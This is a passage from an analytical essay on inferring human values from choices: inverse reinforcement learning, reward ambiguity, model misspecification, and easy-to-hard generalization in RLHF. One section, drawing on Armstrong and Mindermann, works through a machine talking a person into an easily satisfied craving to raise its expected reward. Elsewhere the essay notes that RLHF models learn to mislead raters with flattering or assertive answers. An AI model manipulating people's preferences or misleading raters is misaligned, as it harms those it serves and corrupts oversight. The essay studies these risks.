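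The algorithm gets no labels showing which choices were good, so it needs another way to tell people's skill apart from the best policy. Suppose everybody picks the left-hand of two buttons 75% of the time. Perhaps left is always correct and their skill is halfway between guessing and perfect, or perhaps they are perfect and the best policy is to press left three times in four. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the algorithm can rule out the second kind of explanation under certain conditions. It must start with a description of the skills each situation requires, and situations must share skills, so that lowering everyone's expertise score in one situation would also change the model's predictions in others. Having more demonstrators makes it less likely that a false explanation remains possible.

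The model has one best policy for everybody, which suits tasks like dishwashing better than matters of taste. If nine people always take coffee and one always takes tea, the most likely explanation under the model is that coffee is correct and the tea drinker is choosing at random. A mistake that nearly everyone makes would likewise become part of the best policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) extends the approach from imitation to inferring rewards. In one simulated test, the method improved on ordinary inverse reinforcement learning by an average of 30.3%.

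Another successor varies the planner and is closer to the trusted-choice proposal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) assumes that people have one reward function but look further ahead in some situations than in others. Its method learns the shared rewards together with a separate policy for each planning depth, then estimates which depth people use in each situation. For highway driving, it considers depths from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. Assuming shared rewards is a small-scale version of the claim that rewards learned in one situation apply in another, and it is more plausible for two moments of highway driving than for driving and choosing a pension.

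An observer can also set a limit on how large a person's mistakes might be, without modelling the mistakes themselves. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes several imperfect demonstrators, each with a stated upper limit on how far she falls short of the best possible behaviour, and keeps every reward function under which all of them stay within their limits. An extra demonstrator narrows this set if she enters situations that nobody else has entered and her limit is small enough compared with how much of her behaviour is new. An observer could treat one woman's easy choices and hard choices as two demonstrators, with a small limit for the easy choices and a large one for the hard choices. The hard choices would then contribute little, because their large limit would rule out few reward functions. Somebody still has to supply the limits, and a limit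 that is too small can exclude the woman's true values.

The same change is under way in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's judgements of their output. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), criticises giving each rater a single β, because a person may be reliable on some kinds of question and not on others. It cites newer models in which β depends on the type of question or on the rater's characteristics, such as demographics. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets β depend on the particular responses that the rater is judging.

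If β in the noisy-choice model could take any positive value in each situation, a woman who picks an option 73% of the time would show that she prefers it but not how strongly. Each method recovers some information about strength by restricting how reliability can vary, through shared skills, a short list of planning depths or a declared limit. These restrictions are assumptions that can't be fully tested from the choices.

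### Wrong about more than noise

The coefficient β describes how carefully a person chooses, but an observer can also be wrong about what the person knows, what she can do, and what she is working towards. Steinhardt and Evans give examples of each. A man walks to a café that has already closed, and an observer who assumes he knew the opening hours will conclude that he wanted a walk. Someone who keeps forgetting and resetting her password may appear to enjoy resetting it. If an observer wrongly believes that a person could have done something, the observer may infer that she strongly wanted not to do it.

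These examples would all count as easy choices. Walking to a café is simple, familiar and low-stakes, and the man's preference for coffee is sound. His choice misleads the observer because she is wrong about what he believed. Steinhardt and Evans think observers can safely assume the person has full knowledge in narrow tasks, such as picking a favourite photo from a display, where everything relevant is in front of them. Bernheim's test would also detect the misunderstanding in the café case, but only if somebody asked the man what he thought the opening hours were.

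They also simulate a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and writes it on the last one. One observer assumes that she chooses optimally apart from random noise. A perfectly rational person would write the paper on the first day or never, because waiting gains her nothing. So after six days of delay, this observer is very confident that the paper is worth less to her than the effort of writing it. When she finally writes it, the observer attributes her behaviour mostly to noise and returns to roughly the initial guess about how much she cares. A second observer, who allows that she may overvalue the present, never becomes confident that she doesn't care about the paper.

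Long-term plans cause a different problem. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks she enjoys boring tasks will predict her behaviour correctly 99% of the time. An observer who understands the goal could be right every time, but small errors in his account of the plan could bring him below 99%, and the worse explanation would then give more accurate predictions.

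Trusting only easy choices makes this worse. The observer trusts the 99 days, which are routine and matter little individually, and excludes day 100 because it is unusual and important. The theory that she loves boring tasks then correctly predicts every remaining choice. Much of what people do every day, such as commuting, studying or saving, is a means to something that happens rarely, and an observer who trusts only the daily part could mistake the means for the end. Steinhardt and Evans note that real records already mostly capture the daily part, because internet companies log people reading course notes online but seldom record them taking the exam or getting the job.

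### How much damage a slightly wrong model does

No observer will have a perfect model of how a person chooses, so it matters whether a nearly right model leads to nearly right conclusions about the person's values. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one reassuring one. In both, the model's error is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far its predicted probabilities for a person's actions differ from the true ones, which is zero when they match.

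The discouraging result applies when people choose from a continuous range, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any model, any set of recorded actions and any margin, however small, there is a possible person who differs from the model by less than that margin in every situation and under every reward function, and who is more likely to take the recorded actions than any others. Yet an observer using the model infers badly wrong values from those actions, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs this person by changing her behaviour only at the recorded actions. A single point on a continuous range has almost no probability, so she can strongly favour those points and still be nearly identical to the model overall. Hong and colleagues consider such a person contrived and unlikely to occur in practice.

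The reassuring result rules her out with a smoothness condition, called strong log-concavity, on how a person's behaviour changes with her values. Roughly, if an action becomes less likely as a reward grows, it must not become more likely again as the reward grows further. Somebody who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this condition,

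average squared error in the values ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence,

where c is a positive number that measures how sharply the fit worsens as the assumed values move away from the best ones. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the values.

The condition is reasonable for many choices, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates it. Pressure might violate it too, if people fumble less as a prize grows to a moderate size but more once it becomes enormous.

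Hong and colleagues also work out how large the divergence can be for particular biases. For short-sightedness, the limit is

2 × A × R × |g − h| / ((1 − g)(1 − h)),

where A is the number of actions, R is the largest possible reward, and g and h are the discount factors, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay, that the observer assumes and that the person really uses. The limit grows in proportion to the size of the bias, but it can be too high to be useful. With four actions, a largest reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9, it is 720. A model that gave each of the four actions an equal chance would have a divergence of at most 1.4.

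Their experiments are more encouraging than these numbers. In small grids and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, the error in the inferred values grew gradually with the error in the model. One test used ten human players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then tried to infer the pad's location from the program's behaviour. The more closely their model of the players matched this program, the more accurate the inferred location was, and small errors in the model never caused large errors in the location. The task was easy in one respect, because the only unknown was the pad's horizontal position.

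The reassuring result also requires that the recorded behaviour would uniquely identify the person's values if the observer had the right model. A woman's drink choices can't identify her pension preferences, however well the observer understands how she chooses drinks. The result limits only the error in the inferred values. Hong and colleagues explain that they can't limit how badly a machine pursuing those values would perform in an unfamiliar environment, because in some environments a small error in the values makes a large difference to outcomes.

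## Why extending learned values brings the ambiguity back

Suppose an observer has found a trusted domain D where a woman chooses perfectly, has endless records of her choices there, and has an exactly correct model of how she chooses. He can predict everything she will do inside D. He still can't work out what would be best for her outside it, because many different sets of values make the same choices best in D but different choices best elsewhere.

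### What perfect choices leave open

Ng and Russell noticed this difficulty when they set out the problem in 2000. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, they described the full set of reward functions under which a given pattern of behaviour is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result as a condition that must hold for every action a:

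(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward in each situation, γ is the discount factor, and the tables P_π and P_a give the chances of ending up in each situation after the person's usual action and after action a. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the value of each situation to her if she carries on as usual. The condition means that switching to a once, then going back to her usual behaviour, never leaves her better off.

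Each action she passes up in each situation gives the observer one inequality. In a 10-by-10 grid where she can move in four directions or stay put, he has about 400 inequalities for 100 unknown rewards. A region of reward functions satisfies them, and it always includes the one that is zero everywhere, because every action is then equally good.

Amin and Singh divide this ambiguity into two kinds. Representational ambiguity concerns only the units. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four outcomes lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so nobody needs to choose between them. Experimental ambiguity arises when two reward functions would lead to different behaviour in some environments, but not in those the observer has watched.

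Their example of experimental ambiguity is a creature in a walled grid that always takes a shortest route to a square x. Perhaps only x matters to it, or perhaps another square, y, also matters a little, and the creature passes through y whenever a shortest route to x allows it. An observer can tell these explanations apart by moving the walls. If the creature settles at y whenever y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, y must be worth something to it. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%, the seven extra steps leave x with 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of its value, so y must be worth at least about 48% as much as x.

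Another harmless adjustment, reward shaping, is less obvious than a change of units. Ng and colleagues analysed it in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Give every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose a woman walks from home through a park to a bakery, γ is 0.9, and the only reward is 10 for reaching the bakery. Seen from home, two steps away, the trip is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Now give the park a potential of 10 and everywhere else 0. Entering the park earns her 9, and the bakery earns her 10 − 10 = 0, so the trip is still worth 9. An observer could conclude that she loves the park and doesn't care about bread.

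The mistake does no harm as long as the observer keeps the whole adjusted reward function. If the bakery closes, the adjusted rewards still lead to the right choice, because they give her −10 for leaving the park for home. Going into the park and back out is then worth 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, the same as under the original rewards. The 1999 paper proves that, without further assumptions about the environment, shaping and changes of units are the only adjustments guaranteed not to make behaviour worse.

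### What survives a change of environment

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) works out how much an observer with unlimited data could learn about a reward function from various kinds of evidence. Perfect choices show only which actions are best in each situation. The situation itself could have any value, and each rejected action could be worse by any amount. For example, someone who always chooses tea over coffee may prefer it slightly or enormously.

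An observer can learn more from noisy choices than from perfectly reliable ones. If a woman picks tea 73% of the time and the observer knows β, he can use the noisy-choice formula to calculate how much more she values tea than the alternative. Skalse and colleagues show that the choices of a noisily rational person leave only two ambiguities, shaping and an adjustment involving chance outcomes. This depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form. Because the observer learns from the noise, the more reliable the woman is in D, the less her choices reveal about how strongly she prefers one thing to another, unless D contains gambles or other trade-offs that show it. The right pension for her depends on the strength of her preferences, such as how much income she would give up for safety.

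This ambiguity becomes a problem only when the machine has to act in a different environment from the one where it learned. In the original environment, it can use any reward function that makes the same actions optimal as the woman's real values do. A reward function that is zero everywhere doesn't qualify, because it makes every action optimal.

One difficulty is that the woman's choices reveal little about situations she never enters. Suppose she lives in Lisbon and has never moved to Norway. Life in Norway might be worth nothing to her, or it might be worth 100 while the upheaval of moving there is worth −101. Skalse and colleagues show that a perfect chooser's behaviour puts practically no limit on rewards in places she never visits, provided the penalty for getting there is large enough to explain why she stays away. If her employer then posts her to Norway, the observer doesn't know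 whether to help her settle or help her get home.

The other difficulty arises even in familiar places. Suppose the woman takes a bus that is on time half the days, and the observer has learned that the ride is worth exactly 5 to her on average. She might value a punctual ride at 10 and a late one at 0, or both at 5, or a punctual one at 0 and a late one at 10. If the bus starts running on time nine days in ten, the average becomes 9, 5 or 1. With no limit on the size of the rewards, it could become any number. For example, values of 123.75 for a punctual ride and −113.75 for a late one also average 5 under the old timetable, but they average 100 under the new one. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the chances of the outcomes change, a reward function that fits the old environment perfectly can give any action any value in the new one.

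The observer can rule out that the woman enjoys late buses only because of what he knows about people, since her rides don't show it. The theorem also applies only if the reward can vary separately with every combination of situation, action and outcome. If lateness matters to her equally however it comes about, her other journeys will show how much she minds it. It is reasonable to assume this about buses, but it is still an assumption about her values.

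The guarantees in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) are compatible with this, because they depend on both a reliable demonstrator and suitable environments for the machine to learn from. A trusted domain can supply the demonstrator but lack the environments.

### Two things that always go together

The observer sees less variety when he is confined to easy choices. Suppose the woman's options differ in how much they benefit her (a) and how much they benefit her husband (b). All her trusted choices are about groceries, and the couple share every meal, so a and b are always equal. She always picks the better meal.

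The observer could conclude that she cares only about her own benefit, only about her husband's, or about the average of the two. Each meal she could buy gets the same score under all three rules. For example, a meal with a = b = 7 scores 7, and a meal with a = b = 4 scores 4.

Then she has to choose a pension. Plan X pays her well but stops when she dies, so its benefits are a = 10 and b = 0. Plan Y pays her less but keeps supporting her husband after she dies, so its benefits are a = 4 and b = 5.

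| What she values | Plan X | Plan Y | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a | 10 | 4 | X |
| Only b | 0 | 5 | Y |
| The average of a and b | 5 | 4.5 | X |

Many other rules also fit her grocery choices. Suppose a has weight w and b has weight 1 − w. Plan X is then worth 10w and plan Y is worth 4w + 5(1 − w), or 5 − w. X is better if w is above 5/11, about 0.45, and Y is better if w is below that. Her grocery choices don't restrict w or even show that she wishes her husband well. A woman who put a weight of 2 on her own benefit and −1 on his would buy the same dinners, because she likes the food more than she resents his share.

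Watching her buy more groceries can't help the observer decide between the two rules. Suppose he starts out considering "only a" and "only b" equally likely. Each time she buys another good dinner, he multiplies the odds by the probability of that purchase under the first rule divided by its probability under the second. The two probabilities are the same, so the odds don't change, even after ten thousand dinners. He will also have seen his predictions come true ten thousand times, which may make him more confident about the pension than he should be. Moral theories can similarly agree about ordinary cases and disagree about strange ones.

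Amin and Singh state the general rule in their 2017 work with Nan Jiang on machines that help the same person with many tasks. Each option is described by a list of features. If some weighted sum of those features is the same for every available option, no choice among the options can show how much the person values that sum. In the grocery example, the sum is a − b, which is always 0.

They also define the spread, a score for how much the options vary in the direction in which they vary least. Their limit on the error in the learned values is inversely proportional to the spread, so halving the spread doubles the limit, and with a spread of zero there is no limit. The limit also covers the more common case in which two features nearly always go together. Suppose the woman occasionally chooses between a meal with a = 5 and b = 5 and another with a = 5.1 and b = 4.9, and that her β is 1. If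 only a matters to her, she will pick the second meal 52.5% of the time, and if only b matters, 47.5%. The observer would need about 600 such choices to reach odds of 20 to 1. Until then, slight errors in his model of her could easily outweigh the difference.

### A mistake or a missing value?

The pension choice itself does not settle what the woman values. Suppose the observer uses the average of a and b, which makes X the better plan, and she picks Y. D does not include pensions, so the proposal includes no assumption about how well she chooses them. She may have misread the brochure. Or she may care more about her husband than the observer thought, or care about something he never considered, such as the reputation of the company that offers Y.

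Armstrong and Mindermann formalise this puzzle in an appendix on machines that manipulate people. In their model, a person behaves rationally in ordinary situations, but in a second set of situations a machine has changed their behaviour, perhaps through advertising or, in an extreme case, drugs or brain surgery. They compare the four combinations of two planners and two reward functions. Applied to the pension, with D as the ordinary situations, the combinations are as follows.

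| | She chooses well everywhere | She chooses well only in D |
|---|---|---|
| Her values are the ones the observer extended | Does not fit her choice of Y | Fits: Y was a mistake |
| She has a value he missed | Fits: Y was right | Fits: Y was right, by luck |

Three combinations fit everything she has done. They predict the same behaviour in D, so more data from D can't separate them, and the question arose from her behaviour outside D. If she picks Y every year for ten years, she may be loyal to her husband or may be misreading the same brochure each time. Amin and Singh describe two kinds of ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann add this third kind, which comes from irrationality, and watching her in more environments may not remove it.

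The observer could adopt a fixed policy for disagreements between her choices and his extended values, but both obvious policies are bad. If he counts every disagreement as her mistake, nothing she does outside D could show that those values are wrong. If he counts every disagreement as a value he missed, he is treating her as a perfect maximiser, an interpretation that trusting her easy choices also failed to rule out. A machine built on the second policy could only copy her hard choices, although the purpose of learning her values was to improve on them.

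When a hard choice conflicts with values learned from easy ones, people in practice decide case by case whether the choice or the extension is wrong. Rabin's theorem predicts that a woman who always refuses a small favourable bet will also refuse an enormously favourable large one. If she accepts the large one, most people would conclude that the extension was wrong. But if she puts her savings into a scheme that promises to double them in a month, most would conclude that she was wrong. The conflict has the same form in both cases, and the conclusions differ because of the judgement that people bring to it.

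A machine that can influence the woman has a reason to exploit this uncertainty. Suppose that, left alone, she gets 10 by her ordinary values. The machine could instead talk her into a craving that is very easy to satisfy. Her ordinary values would then give the result 9.5, but the new craving would give it 100. If the machine thinks there is a 1% chance that the craving expresses what she really values, it calculates

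0.99 × 9.5 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 10.4

and talks her into it. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that even present-day systems may do something similar by showing people manipulative advertisements and then concluding from the sales that people like the product. They define overriding a person's reward function as putting the person in a situation where their behaviour brings high regret by that reward function. The definition captures what is wrong with the craving, but a machine can apply it only after somebody has decided which reward function is hers.

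### Watching situations that separate values

The most direct way to solve the grocery problem is to find choices in which a and b differ. Amin and Singh prove in their 2016 paper that this can work extremely well. They assume that the observer can create any environment he likes out of a fixed set of outcomes. He first pairs the outcomes, keeps the one the person prefers from each pair, and repeats this until only the best remains. He finds the worst in the same way. He then offers a choice between each remaining outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the person is nearly indifferent. If she is indifferent between an outcome and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, that outcome is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.

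The method is quick because the observer can test many outcomes in one environment. With 100 outcomes, it takes about seven rounds to find the best, about seven more to find the worst, and ten rounds of gambles to determine every value to within about a thousandth. These two dozen environments are enough to remove all the experimental ambiguity.

But these gambles are hard choices. To use the method on somebody's whole life, an observer would have to ask her to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble between the best and the worst things that could happen to her. The experiments on lotteries suggest that people make such choices badly even for small sums.

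Amin and Singh consider it unrealistic that an observer could control the environment so completely, so they also study one with only a limited set of environments. Any ambiguity that remains after he has tried them all is permanent. They show that he can get nearly as far with few observations by always choosing next the environment that is guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions. Each new environment tends to add less than the ones before it. An observer confined to D is in this position, and he will never learn about her husband from environments that contain only groceries.

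In the 2017 work, the machine doesn't choose its tasks. It proposes what to do in each one, and the person corrects it whenever its proposal is significantly worse than the best. The machine keeps track of a region of possible values and acts on the centre of that region. Every correction rules out everything on one side of the centre, and the machine encloses the rest in the smallest possible ellipsoid, whose centre it uses next. With d features and a tolerance of ε, it will make at most

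2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d / ε)

mistakes, however awkward the tasks. With two features and a tolerance of 0.1, that is 48 mistakes, and with ten features it is about 1,060.

This doesn't guarantee that the machine learns the person's values. If the tasks are all groceries, the machine makes no mistakes and learns nothing about how a compares with b. Suppose it starts out weighting them equally, while the woman's true weights are 0.2 on herself and 0.8 on her husband. It shops for her flawlessly for years, then proposes plan X, which is worth 2 to her, although plan Y is worth 4.8. Under the proof, this is just one of the 48 mistakes. One more mistake hardly matters in household tasks, but people usually can't correct a wrong pension after they have lived on it. The proof also assumes that the woman notices the mistake and knows the best plan. That means assuming she is reliable about pensions, which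 the trusted-choice proposal was designed to avoid.

An observer could look for easy choices that separate the same features. When one slice of cake is left, the woman can eat it or leave it for her husband. The choice is simple, familiar and low-stakes, and a and b differ. If she usually leaves the slice, the observer has some evidence that her weight on b is high. But to apply this to the pension, the observer must assume that she weighs her husband's cake against her own the same way she weighs his income in old age against hers. People tend to be more generous when they have little to lose, as Camerer and Hogarth found.

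Varied situations therefore help only if the person still chooses well in them and the weights carry over, and even then only with features that the observer has thought to list. Variety is also in tension with trust. An observer trusts familiar situations because they resemble what the person has met before, but features that usually occur together tend to occur separately in unusual situations. The same tension appears in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), where an extra demonstrator helps if she is reliable in situations that nobody else has entered.

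### Starting from a guess

If several reward functions fit the evidence, the observer can choose among them by a rule or give each a starting probability. Ng and Russell, for example, combined their widest-margin rule with a preference for reward functions that gave no reward in most situations.

In the grocery example, every way of splitting a total weight of 1 between a and b fits equally well and makes the better dinner better by the same margin, so only some further preference can decide between them. A preference for using as few features as possible selects "only a" and "only b", which lead to different pension choices. A preference for small squared weights selects the average of the two, and so plan X. Penalising the sum of the weights' absolute values is a common way to favour simple reward functions, but it can't decide between splits where both weights are between 0 and 1, because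 that sum is always 1.

Starting probabilities have the same effect. If the observer considers every w between 0 and 1 equally likely, the chance that X is better is 6/11, or about 55%, and it stays there however many grocery choices he sees. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about learning algorithms in general. If the situations a machine can reach after the change are very different from the ones it learned in, the rewards it assigns there will mostly reflect the algorithm's built-in tendencies.

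Other people's choices are a better source of starting probabilities. If most couples with similar incomes who understood the choice picked a plan that provides for both partners, the observer can reasonably guess that this woman would want one too. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, notes that Spotify can predict which unfamiliar bands somebody will like by comparing her with other listeners. He doubts that the approach extends to all of human life, because many situations are too personal to have close parallels, and outcomes that have never happened have none. The approach also assumes that the woman's values are similar to those of the other people and that they chose well, although the pension choices in the records were hard for them too.

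### Inferring values from other values

De Font-Reaulx calls the underlying difficulty the value generalization problem. People care about far more than they ever get to show. He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, for example, but has never had to run away from one. The problem grows with a machine's power. Picking the next song takes very little information about us, but a program that could cause or prevent a catastrophe would need information about how we would judge outcomes nobody has ever faced.

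De Font-Reaulx's solution starts from the fact that we predict one another's values all the time. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He can infer this without knowing how the cousin behaves around scorpions, by supposing that the cousin values health and believes scorpions threaten it. Many of our values are instrumental like this, in that we want one thing for the sake of another. He argues that a machine could use these connections to work out values that it has never seen anybody act on.

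He proposes a formula for the value of an outcome o:

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of o's impact on every other outcome that it affects

Here r(o) is what o is worth for its own sake. The impact of o on another outcome is how much o changes the expected value from that outcome, according to the person's own beliefs. To add some numbers to his example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine, suppose flu is worth −50 to her and she believes the vaccine cuts her chance of catching it from 30% to 10%. Her expected loss from flu falls from 15 to 5, so being vaccinated is worth 10 to her even if she doesn't value it for its own sake. If she believed she was already immune, it would be worth nothing.

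An ordinary reward function can leave this information out. A machine that sees Miriam get the vaccine may record that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. It couldn't then infer that she wants to avoid flu, and it would keep booking injections after a pill had made them pointless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the same objection to preferences that come without reasons, but de Font-Reaulx offers a way to calculate with the reasons.

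This is the most promising remedy for the trusted-choice proposal, because it lets the observer use what he learns from choices about tea to judge choices about pensions. Many hard decisions are about new ways to get things people already want. If he knows that the woman wants her husband to be able to pay the rent, and that she believes he couldn't do so without a survivor's pension, he can infer that she values such a pension even though she has never bought one. Her choice of a plan without one would then look like a mistake, or at least give him a reason to check whether she understood the plan.

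The method can't find the weights between ends, though. She may want both her own comfort and her husband's for their own sake, and the formula doesn't determine how r for one compares with r for the other. The dinners serve both ends equally, so we can't learn the weights from them. Inferring ends from means is also uncertain. De Font-Reaulx says that an observer who sees Miriam get vaccinated can infer that she wants to avoid flu, but she might have done it because her employer insisted.

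The method adds two assumptions. The first is that a person's values fit together as the formula requires, with each means valued according to the ends it serves. De Font-Reaulx thinks neuroscience overwhelmingly supports this. But people don't calculate expected value reliably if they misprice a riskless box of money, or if their choice of programme depends on whether a question is worded in terms of lives saved or lives lost. The second assumption is that the observer knows what the person believes, which her choices also don't show directly.

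De Font-Reaulx leaves open how a machine should treat values that rest on false beliefs. For example, a man may value smoking only because he wrongly believes that it hardly affects his health. A machine could serve the value he has or the one he would have if he knew the facts. Trusting easy choices doesn't settle which value to serve, since lighting a cigarette is one of the easiest choices he makes.

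De Font-Reaulx's most hopeful claim is that machines will easily predict our attitudes to unprecedented disasters, because a disaster damages nearly everything we are known to care about. The grocery example supports him up to a point. If plan Z offers a = 3 and b = 4, plan Y is better for everyone who gives both features some positive weight, so the observer can reject Z without knowing the weights. Extending learned values is much safer when an option is worse in every respect than when it is better in some and worse in others, as options in hard decisions usually are.

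### Holding back and asking

The observer can keep every reward function that fits the observed choices, act when they agree, and hold back when they don't. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a setting that suits this approach. A person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but the robot doesn't know at first what that reward is, so it has a reason to find out.

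Uncertainty about w doesn't settle which plan the machine should buy, however. Suppose it has to buy plan X or plan Y today, and w could be anything from 0 to 1. One cautious rule is to choose the plan with the best worst case. X could turn out to be worth 0 and Y is worth at least 4, so the machine buys Y. Another cautious rule is to minimize the largest possible regret, meaning how much less the chosen plan is worth than the other one. X could be worth 5 less than Y, if only her husband's benefit matters to the woman, and Y could be worth 6 less than X, if only her own does, so the machine buys X. The two rules reflect different attitudes to risk, and the machine would need information about the woman's own attitude to choose between them. Buying nothing isn't neutral either, since she will grow old whether or not she has a plan.

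A cautious machine also needs someone to limit the possible reward functions beforehand. If it takes the theorems literally and keeps every reward function that fits, including those on which the woman resents her husband or would secretly love Norway, the reward functions will disagree about nearly everything outside D. A machine that acts only when they all agree would then never act on a hard decision. It could act if it ignored the strange reward functions, but somebody would have to judge which ones are too strange to consider.

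Asking is usually better than guessing, and the machine doesn't need to learn all her values first. To choose between X and Y, it only has to determine whether w is above or below 5/11. It could show her both sums and ask whether she would take a smaller pension to keep her husband's income secure if she died first. She may find this much easier to answer than a question about which of two brochures is better.

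But her answer is still a choice about a hard decision, and it may change with the wording, just as the price she put on a guaranteed income changed when the question mentioned cost instead of safety. An observer who relies on asking her therefore moves part of the hard decision into D and assumes that people answer questions about pensions more reliably than they choose pensions.

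## Human ratings of AI output as a test of the idea

Companies train AI models partly on people's ratings of what the models write. Some answers are hard to judge, and raters judge some well and others badly. In subjects such as mathematics, researchers know the right answers, so they can test whether a model that learns from cases people judge reliably still does well on cases they don't.

### How ratings become a goal

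A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of writing. Developers then often apply reinforcement learning from human feedback. People grade or compare some of the model's answers, and the developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then adjust the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, since paying people to rate every practice answer would cost too much. The reward model plays the same role as the reward function that an observer infers from the woman's choices, and it learns the raters' mistakes too.

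Raters make more of these mistakes when a question is complex. They overlook subtle errors and tend to approve answers that are long, assertive or flattering, according to research reviewed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that even experts get at most 72% of a set of difficult graduate-level science questions right, compared with about 90% of the questions in a broad exam for AI models. Checking an answer can be easier than finding one, so raters may do better than these figures suggest, but easy questions are still the natural place to trust their choices.

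### Training on easy questions

Most experiments on this idea use training examples with correct answers from an answer key, so the researchers assume reliability and test only transfer.

Recent results are less encouraging than the first ones. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the results of thousands of AI models to estimate how hard each question was in six test sets. They assumed that a model's chance of a correct answer follows the noisy-choice formula, with the model's ability minus the question's difficulty in place of βd. They sorted each set into ten groups from easiest to hardest, trained a model further on one group, and tested it on the other nine. The gains were largest in groups of similar difficulty and shrank as the gap widened. When the gap was large, the model sometimes did worse than before the extra training.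 On one broad set of academic questions, a model trained on the easiest group improved on other easy groups, but the benefit faded quickly from the middle of the range upwards.

Hase and colleagues had been much more optimistic the year before. They tested models on hard questions after giving them easy examples, hard examples or none, and calculated how much of the benefit of hard examples the easy ones provided:

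share of the gap recovered = (score with easy examples − score with none) / (score with hard examples − score with none).

If a model scores 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples have recovered 80% of the gap. Across four sets of questions, easy examples usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap, and they recovered less when the test questions were much harder than the examples. On college science questions, American eighth-grade examples recovered 74% and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

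Hase and colleagues also put errors into the training answers, at twice the rate for hard questions as for easy ones, to imitate people who make more mistakes on hard questions. Once 10% of the easy answers and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, a model did better on college questions after training on the easy set than on the hard set. So when human error rises steeply enough with difficulty, ignoring people's judgements about hard questions can give better results, even on hard questions.

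Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, used competition mathematics problems graded from level 1 to level 5. They trained one model to write solutions and a second to judge them step by step, using only solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3. The second model then scored attempts at the harder problems, for which neither model had seen an answer. By choosing among 1,024 attempts at each problem in this way, their best system solved 52.5% of the test problems. The test also included easy problems, so this figure overstates its success on the hard ones. Sun and colleagues did not calculate a share of the gap recovered, because models trained only on easier problems sometimes beat models trained on all levels.

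Kordi and colleagues think the earlier studies overestimated transfer, but part of the disagreement is about whether a hard question is one that is hard for machines or for people. Kordi and colleagues ranked questions by how often machines fail them, while the earlier studies relied mostly on human measures such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps. The two kinds of ranking don't reliably agree. The number of reasoning steps correlated moderately with machine difficulty in one set of mathematics problems (0.49) and hardly at all in another (−0.08).

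The trusted-choice proposal leaves out hard cases because people make mistakes in them, so difficulty for humans matters more here than difficulty for machines. In that respect, the older results are the closer test. But questions that people find easy probably include some that machines find hard, and this accidental variety may be why models learn so much from them. An observer who sees only grocery choices may not get that variety.

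*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that models trained on a box-pushing puzzle and a card game did better on harder versions, with larger grids, more boxes or bigger numbers, when their training examples included the reasoning as well as the answer. A record of a woman's choices is more like a list of answers. If the same holds for values, asking why she chose the cheaper savings account may teach an observer more than watching her choose it again.

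In experiments for *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), nearly every method of training on only easier versions of a task also improved performance on harder versions. Models had more trouble applying a procedure to a problem that represented it differently. Going from choosing tea to choosing a pension makes the problem harder and also changes how it is represented.

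### Learning from a weaker teacher

Developers could train a model on unreliable human judgements about hard questions, rather than avoid those questions, and hope that the model does better than its teachers. Collin Burns and colleagues tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by using a small model in place of the human rater. They trained a larger model on the small model's labels, some of which were wrong. The usual score for such experiments, the performance gap recovered, is 0% if the larger model does no better than its teacher and 100% if it does as well as it would have after training on correct answers.

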